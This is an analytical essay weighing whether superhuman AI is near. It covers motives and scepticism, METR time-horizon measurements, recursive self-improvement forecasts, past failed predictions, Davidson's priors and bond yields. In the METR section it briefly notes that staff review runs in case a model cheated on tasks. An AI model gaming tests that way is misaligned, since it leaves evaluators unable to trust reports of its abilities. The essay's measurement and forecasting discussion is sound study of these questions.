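Many people doubt the near-term claim because they do not trust those who make it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI is central to how AI companies attract investment. Larger models are enormously expensive to build, and when the present model earns too little, companies can justify the spending by what the next one might do. People can also use the promise of AGI to excuse almost any harm. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed worries about the energy that data centres use, arguing that AI has a better chance of solving climate change than people, who will not organise themselves to do it. The institute adds that governments can treat the race to AGI as unstoppable and so neglect the effects of AI that people already feel.

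Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that leaked documents showed OpenAI had defined AGI as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A machine that was very good at selling advertisements could meet that definition without matching people at other tasks.

Marcus thinks making outlandish claims is now "practically in the job description" of a chief executive. He lists failed forecasts by Elon Musk, such as AGI by 2025, and tests claims about a singularity against ten tasks he chose for a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. By his count, current AI can do at most two of them. Marcus has his own interest in the result, because he hopes to win the bet and much of his reputation depends on his scepticism. That is a reason for others to check his count, which they can do because he has published the tasks.

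Some sceptics apply the hype argument whatever the companies say. In 2025 and early 2026 several executives backed away from the term AGI. Altman called it "not a super useful term", and Marc Benioff of Salesforce described it as marketing "hypnosis". Gizmodo took the retreat as a sign that language models cannot reach AGI. But if executives are selling something when they say AGI is near, and admitting failure when they stop saying it, then nothing they say could count in favour of the claim. The AI Now Institute argues that even warnings of human extinction serve the industry, because they make its products seem all-powerful. Such warnings may have that effect whether or not the products ever become that powerful.

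Secrecy makes the problem of trust worse. A company can describe what an unreleased model has done, but outsiders cannot run the model, and Anthropic has redacted some of the evidence about its own progress. Yudkowsky argues that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge in the field rather than the average, so people outside the leading project cannot judge from their own knowledge how close the breakthrough is. The people who know most are therefore among those with the most to gain from exaggerating. An outsider can reasonably give a company's report little weight until someone independent has checked it, without taking the report as evidence that the company has nothing.

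### Who gains from doubt

In *October Newsletter*, Baum introduced two papers he published in 2018, one on the political use of doubt about superintelligence and the other on misinformation. The first distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. His main example of politicised scepticism is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about whether smoking causes cancer to hold off regulation. Producers of fossil fuels and industrial chemicals later copied the method.

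An AI company could likewise tell governments that superintelligence is science fiction and that rules against it are premature. Baum thought this might work even better than it had for tobacco. The people who understand AI best are those who build it, whereas tobacco farmers did not do the research on cancer. Nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet, so uncertainty about superintelligence would be hard to remove. Some AI companies also run the websites where people get their news.

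In 2018 he found only hints of such a campaign. He suspected that some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding before when grand promises were not met. After the critical Lighthill report of 1973, for example, Britain's Science Research Council cut its support for AI. A researcher who remembers such cuts has an incentive to make modest claims about AI, whatever its actual prospects.

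Since then, the largest AI companies have mostly advertised that superintelligence is coming, which is the opposite of what the comparison with tobacco suggests. Baum did allow that companies might voice concern in order to look responsible. But unlike a cigarette maker, an AI company also has reason to boast of how powerful its product will become, because that power is what it sells. It gains most if investors think its machines will be able to do nearly anything and regulators think they will be safe. It therefore benefits mainly from doubt about whether AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy makes this charge, arguing that developers whose salaries and stock options depend on building AI freely will find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe.

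Baum's second paper, which also appears in *AI and the Singularity*, is about false statements and how to correct them. His clearest example is Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build AGI. A survey had found 45, including one at Harvard, Pinker's university. Correcting such a statement may not be enough. In experiments Baum describes, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They could repeat the correction when asked, but still named the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. Someone who once read that nobody was trying to build AGI might likewise still think of it as a fantasy after learning of the projects. Baum concludes that preventing false claims from spreading is more effective than correcting them later.

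He also uses "misinformation" for whichever side of an unresolved debate turns out to be wrong, which is too broad. An honest forecaster who says AGI is thirty years away would be spreading misinformation if it arrived in ten, and nobody could identify the misinformation until it was too late to prevent it.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy have a similar difficulty. They sort doubts about the risks of AI by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the doubts are mistaken. For instance, they classify as a "time illusion" the view that superintelligence is hundreds of years away and so not worth working on now. They answer that making it safe might take even longer, which is a good reason to start early but doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. They also suggest that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible should prove that it could never arise,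 but people who doubt only that it will arrive soon don't need to prove that.

They are more careful about motives, saying that they cannot in good faith accuse any particular sceptic of a hidden agenda and advising readers to look for one on both sides. Yampolskiy was less cautious in an earlier survey, which compares people who deny the risk with people who deny climate change and defines them as contradicting a scientific consensus. Baum, who shares his concern about superintelligence, wrote in 2018 that there was no consensus on it.

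### The same scrutiny for believers

Money can influence people who warn about AI as well as those who sell it. Some of those who warn about it earn their living from AI safety research, and their field would shrink if governments and donors decided that superintelligence was a century away. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy deny that the field could be a scheme to collect money, arguing that humanity would be better off if safety proved easy and the researchers lost their jobs. That outcome would be good for humanity, but the researchers would still be out of work, so they have a conflict of interest.

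Belief can bring influence too. Someone who persuades a government that superintelligence is near becomes a person it needs to consult. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and says that policy in America, Britain and the European Union has concentrated on speculative future systems. Doubters can also win attention, and a well-known sceptic would have something to lose by changing his mind.

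Closed communities are another cause. If people mostly read and talk to one another, their forecasts can fall from ten years to five and then to two without any new evidence, because each person treats the others' forecasts as evidence. The comments on Yudkowsky's essay at LessWrong, a forum popular with believers, give a small example of how such a group can discourage doubt. One reader complained that Yudkowsky and his colleagues simply assumed that AI would overtake people suddenly, and asked for evidence. Other readers voted the comment down to a negative score, but one member answered it with a list of arguments, and another objected to the votes because he did not want people to feel punished for asking.

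Critics often compare the belief that machines will soon match or exceed human intelligence to religious prophecy. In both, a small group foresees the end of ordinary life within its own lifetime, followed by paradise or destruction. Such prophecies have a poor record, so the likeness is a fair reason to consider the belief unlikely at first, but it is not a strong argument beyond that. In 1939, talk of a bomb that could destroy a city would have sounded much the same. The physicist Enrico Fermi was then 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

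### When a cause discredits a belief

Finding the cause of a belief does not show that the belief is false. Suppose a friend says that it is raining. If she has looked out of the window, her belief is good evidence because it depends on the weather. If she is gloomy and says so every morning, you learn nothing about the weather from her, though it may still be raining. A cause undermines a belief only if it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Even then, only the person's belief stops counting as evidence, and any independent evidence still counts.

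Suppose an executive who owns shares in an AI company announces that superintelligence is near. To use invented figures, he would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a listener who gave the claim a probability of 0.1 should raise it to about 0.14. If he would be equally likely to say it either way, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 0.1. Exposing his motive can therefore cancel the increase, but it gives her no reason to go below 0.1 unless he would have been more likely to speak if the claim were false, perhaps because a company that really had such a machine would keep quiet about it.

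Financial interest is a weaker reason to doubt the idea of superintelligence itself. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies to the writer Ted Chiang, who had treated the fear of AI as a product of Silicon Valley. The modern theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology tycoons did. Good had described the intelligence explosion decades earlier. People would therefore have held the belief without the industry's money, though the money may explain why so many now hold it and why the predicted dates have become so close. The early believers may have had other motives, such as a love of science fiction, which a critic would have to examine separately.

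Yudkowsky describes a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He thinks they wanted to damp down hype and win the audience's approval. If so, they would have said the same thing however near AGI was, and their agreement was little evidence that it was far off.

He then asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident that no system would correctly solve 80 or 90% of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, in that time. The best systems were then getting 50 to 60% right. Within months, researchers reported a score of up to 70%. Whatever the panelist's motive, the forecast depended on facts about the technology, and other people could check it.

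Yudkowsky takes the silence to mean that the panel was confident without having a real model of future progress. But he is an opponent guessing at their motives, and his question was harder than it sounds. A doctor may know that a patient will need months to recover, yet be unable to name the easiest thing the patient still won't be able to do in two weeks.

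## The case that superhuman AI is near

People who expect superhuman AI within a few years mostly argue from measurements, which others can check even if they distrust the people citing them. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially for years. If this continues, AI systems will soon complete projects that take a skilled person months. AI research consists largely of such projects, so AI systems would do more and more of it, and progress would speed up until machines were far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

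### How METR measures a time horizon

The main evidence for the trend is METR's time horizon. Ordinary benchmarks are poor measures of long-term progress because models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then replace the test with a harder one whose scores are not comparable. Second Thoughts points out that nobody has built a benchmark with some questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and others hard enough to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. At METR, Kwa and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by combining three sets of tasks and ranking every task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

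METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates task lengths. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

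Each model then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run programs and other tools. Scoring is automatic, and METR's staff review suspicious runs in case the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near 1 for short tasks to near 0 for long ones. One way to write it is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and k that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives a one-half chance of success. A model with a horizon of two hours and a k of 1 would have an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

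The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works. When models succeed, they typically finish several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

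METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses task length as a measure of ability, on the grounds that AI agents more often fail to string many actions together than lack the skill for any single step. Some short tasks are very hard, but human completion times predicted quite well which tasks the models would manage.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that release and are approximate, because METR corrected an error in its calculations in March. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which gave them after the correction.

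| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
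| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes the Mythos Preview result as the upper edge of what METR could measure. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, about eight doublings, in little more than three years, so it doubled on average in less than five months.

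METR's doubling times depend on where the trend line starts. From 2019 onwards, the horizon doubled every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. It doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Believers take the shorter doubling times as a sign that progress is accelerating. It may be, but the period since 2024 contains the fewest models, and the newest models have the least certain horizons. The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used, and on METR's old set it was 165 days from 2023 rather than 131.

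The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. If a model solves nearly all of the hardest tasks, the results put almost no upper limit on its ability. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes.

The rate of growth looks more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He also could not rule out that METR had given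 the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues also describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

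### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, publishes another common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The calculation estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so Epoch can compare old and new models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

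The ECI has risen steadily for years, as even the sceptic Naam accepts. He also describes a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, every five points on the ECI went with about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. A horizon that doubles every four months corresponds to a gain of 15 points a year, and one that doubles every seven months to about nine.

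Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is useful for getting around the limits of METR's tasks, but it does not independently confirm the trend, because he assumes that the old relation between the index and the horizon still holds.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems for which it had little early data. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also makes some recent jumps in time horizon look smaller. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over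 AI progress* that Mythos Preview was not far above the trend on the ECI.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

### From the trend to a date

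A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate gives a date by simple arithmetic:

months needed = log₂(target horizon / present horizon) × months per doubling

If the time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it would take about 3.4 doublings from then to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and about 7 to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
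|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months, March 2027 | 21 months, February 2028 |
| 4 months | 14 months, July 2027 | 28 months, September 2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months, May 2028 | 49 months, June 2030 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, AI would be able to complete year-long software projects with a 50% success rate by the middle of 2030. Anyone who accepts the trend but still thinks such systems are decades away must expect the growth to slow a great deal.

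An error in the starting point makes little difference to the dates. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter than 16 hours, the dates are 1.2 doublings later, or about five months at the four-month rate. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Starting from 4 hours adds two doublings, or eight months. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates.

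The doubling time matters much more. Changing it from four months to seven delays year-long tasks by 21 months, and the calculation also assumes that the rate will hold for seven more doublings, nearly as many as have happened since GPT-4. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption that growth will continue at close to the recent rate. In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. This gives the assumption some support, but a good fit to past data cannot show when a trend will end. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language press report.

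The argument also depends on the trend extending beyond software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so models may handle day-long tasks in one field while failing at tasks of a few minutes in another. Believers can answer that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter is less than seven doublings behind, or about 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. But the answer works only if the horizon for messy everyday work is growing as fast as the one for tidy tests, and Naam denies that it is.

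### Adding the feedback loop

People can complete year-long software projects, so an AI that could do the same would not necessarily be superhuman. Believers rely on recursive self-improvement (RSI) to get from that level to superhuman AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a process in which each new model does more of a company's coding and experiments than the last, so the next one arrives sooner.

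The strongest evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase. The true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

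A small pilot experiment points the same way. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered a single task and compared two AI assistants, so it does not show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

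Even modest feedback brings the dates forward. Suppose, with invented figures, that the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings would then take 21 months instead of 28. If the pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. No real machine could do that, so the formula must fail at some point, but forecasts of this kind can go from impressive software to superintelligence within a year or two because each step is shorter than the last. METR's time horizons up to March 2025 did not show this pattern. An exponential curve fitted them much better than a hyperbolic curve, which, like the formula above, reaches infinity at a fixed date. Believers have to argue that the feedback became important only after March 2025.

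### Who expects it, and how soon

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises METR's test, quotes the group calling it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In the original scenario, AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it would complete tasks that take them more than a year. The group later revised its forecasts, but in November 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be "happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects his statement and several others like it.

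Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" limits the claim to what would follow if the trend and the feedback both continued. Her formal forecasts have been more cautious, and at least one was too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below roughly 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

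Other forecasters were also surprised. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or an obstacle could intervene. In November he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or "might not" arrive within a year.

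OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance the science of deep learning by March 2028, and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. The company's internal figures are some evidence for this. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 13% in March. OpenAI also says that people remain central to the work, and one cannot infer from the goal how likely the company thinks it is to succeed.

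Anthropic has defined a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached it. After METR's report, Cotra thought they had. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

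None of these statements gives a probability that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date, so they are hard to compare with the surveys or to check for accuracy later. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or the government will be overthrown. One reader might take that to mean 5% and another 40%. Mother Jones describes his timing as an outlier even among people who worry about such outcomes, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

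## Doubt based on the record of past predictions

For about seventy years, people have predicted that machines would soon match human intelligence. By most definitions, none of the predictions whose dates have passed came true. Many sceptics conclude that the latest predictions deserve little credence too. They are taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how often similar predictions came true rather than from the details of the case. The argument requires no knowledge of language models, and it applies even if METR's measurements are all correct.

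### The failed forecasts

AI researchers trace their field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop among its five case studies.

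Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotation, so it is weaker evidence of his views than Simon's book is of Simon's.

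The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence research for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, before the council cut its funding for the field. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His explanation was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. That explanation can become outdated when methods change, even as the record of failure grows.

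Famous cases may be unrepresentative, since people remember the most embarrassing forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, therefore used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart.

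They also tested two jokes about AI forecasters. One is that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. They rejected this idea because only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check were within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. The other is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too late to embarrass him during his career. The forecasts fit this joke better, with 34 of the 95 putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

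Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AGI in twenty years may never get any feedback.

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Forecasts by I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts by the kind of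 person who made them.

| Who made the forecast | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. If the pattern is real, the joke about twenty years applies much more to futurists and people working on AGI than to AI researchers in general. This would be unsurprising, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. The early forecasters were also not typical of their colleagues. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

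The record is therefore less uniform than the argument implies. It was also short when Armstrong and Sotala examined it, because most of the forecasts they had collected were for later years. We should also expect a run of failed forecasts before AGI arrives, however soon that is. Simon's forecast for 1985 will still have been wrong if someone builds AGI in 2030.

The record does show that a confident forecast is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. If some experts predict in every decade that AGI is about twenty years away, another such prediction is nearly as likely when AGI is far off as when it is close, so it should hardly change a listener's mind. The listener still has to consider any measurements the forecaster cites.

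Believers can say that they now have such measurements, whereas Simon had no trend to extrapolate. But some older forecasters had trends too. They used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when computers would become as powerful as the brain, and they expected AI to arrive then. Armstrong and Sotala object that this assumes AI requires only "grind", meaning work and money, and no new "insight". People can often predict how long grind will take, but rarely when an insight will come; the paper's example is the Riemann hypothesis. The same objection applies to METR's trend. Extrapolating it for several more years is reasonable if AGI needs only more of the same work, or if new ideas keep arriving about as regularly as they have since 2019.

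### How low the starting credence should be

A claim that deserves little credence could have one chance in ten of being true, or one in a thousand. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate the probability. He asked what a person should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much work had gone into AI since then and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

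Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed to happen in n trials, and we know nothing else about it, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. Treating each year since 1956 as a trial, Davidson got a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But the rule gives a chance of one half before any trials, so it implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year, which he thought was absurd.

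Davidson therefore replaced one half with a more sensible starting figure. If the chance in the first year was 1 in X, then in the version he prefers the chance in the next year, after n years of failure, is 1/(X + n). For example, if the first-year chance was 1 in 300 and 70 years have failed, the chance next year is 1 in 370. The chance of failing for ten more years is then:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

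Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 369/379, so the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting figures, alongside the chance each would have implied for the first ten years.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
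| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Davidson thought 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was a reasonable range for the chance of success in the first year. Within this range, the seventy years of failure make little difference. Someone who started at 1 in 300 never expected quick success, so her estimate of the chance of success within ten years falls only from 3.2% to 2.6%. The failures would greatly lower the estimate only of someone as optimistic as Simon. Davidson concluded that a sceptic with a very low credence gets it mainly from believing that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, and only slightly from the record.

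The method also treats all years alike, although a few dozen people with slow machines worked on AI in 1957 and the world's largest companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it in 2026. If success depends on effort, a trial should be a certain amount of growth in research or computing, not a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that the next ten years will contain as many trials as the last seventy. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, the chance of success in those ten years is then 1 − 369/439, or about 16% instead of 2.6%.

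Davidson made this change using forecasts of how fast research and computing would grow. With his central starting figures, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He combined these, giving some weight to AGI being impossible, and got 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. When effort is counted, the chance also falls if effort stops growing. If investors lose patience in 2029, for example, the following decade will have fewer trials than this one.

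The starting figure depends on a reference class, the set of earlier cases to which the new one supposedly belongs. Davidson considered ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science is explicitly trying to build. Many of these succeed within a few decades, which suggests a fairly high chance. He also considered technologies that transform work and society, which are very rare. AGI would belong to both classes. A sceptic could instead choose failed prophecies of the end of the world. Kurzweil put AI among the many computing technologies that have improved exponentially. Each choice is an outside view, and the record gives no basis for choosing among them.

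Some readers reject the whole approach. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, objects that AI research had no clear-cut first trial and that giving one a probability makes no sense. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are a convenient way to spread one's credence over how much total effort AGI will take, and need not be real events. He found that spreading it in other ways gave similar answers if the inputs were similar. This seems right, but it also means that the formula adds little to the judgement that goes into it.

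Davidson's result is only a prior. A person who starts at 2.6% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 37 to reach even odds, while a person who starts at 16% needs a ratio of only a little more than 5. METR's measurements, the solution of famous mathematical problems and the other evidence since 2021 could plausibly provide a ratio of 5. Whether they provide a ratio of 37 depends on how probable such progress would have been if AGI were still decades away.

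### What investors seem to believe

Some sceptics look at financial markets instead of forecasts, because investors lose money when they are wrong, while forecasters lose little. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. They define transformative AI as either AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or AI that causes human extinction.

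If you expect to be ten times richer in fifteen years, an extra thousand dollars will matter much less to you then than it does now. You will want to save less and borrow more, and if most people feel the same, lenders can charge more. If you expect everyone to be dead in fifteen years, you also have little reason to save. Both expectations should therefore raise interest rates. A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, expresses the idea in a simple form:

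real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because growth might raise them while higher interest rates or the risk of extinction would lower them.

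When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in an online post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper supports the link between real rates and growth with data from several countries, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth, though they call one such comparison only correlational.

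Real rates are no longer low. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, puts the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.78% on 23 November 2026, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier. The 30-year yield was 3.19%. At an auction four days earlier, the ten-year bonds sold at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at any such auction since July 2002.

A rough calculation suggests what these figures can and cannot rule out. Suppose that a bond is worth nothing to its owner if, before it pays, humanity dies out or everyone becomes so rich that money no longer matters. Investors who think this has a probability p will pay only 1 − p times the usual price. If the ten-year real yield would otherwise be 2%, then:

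1 + yield = 1.02 × (1 − p)^(−1/10)

The yield would be about 9.3% if p were 50%, more than three times the actual 2.78%, and about 3.1% if p were 10%. Investors therefore don't seem to think there is an even chance of such an extreme outcome within ten years, but their behaviour is compatible with a chance of several percent. The calculation can't be more precise because nobody can observe what the yield would be without AI. The actual yield implies a probability of about 7% if the yield without AI would be 2%, and about 16% if it would be 1%.

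High interest rates also have several ordinary causes. In Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026), investors and analysts attribute the rise largely to heavy borrowing. By mid-August, technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and governments were running large deficits. Markets also expected central banks to raise rates. The technology companies are borrowing to build data centres, so their executives' hopes for AI are part of the cause, but the lenders need not share those hopes. Ten-year real yields reached 4.41% in January 2000, when hardly any investors expected superintelligence.

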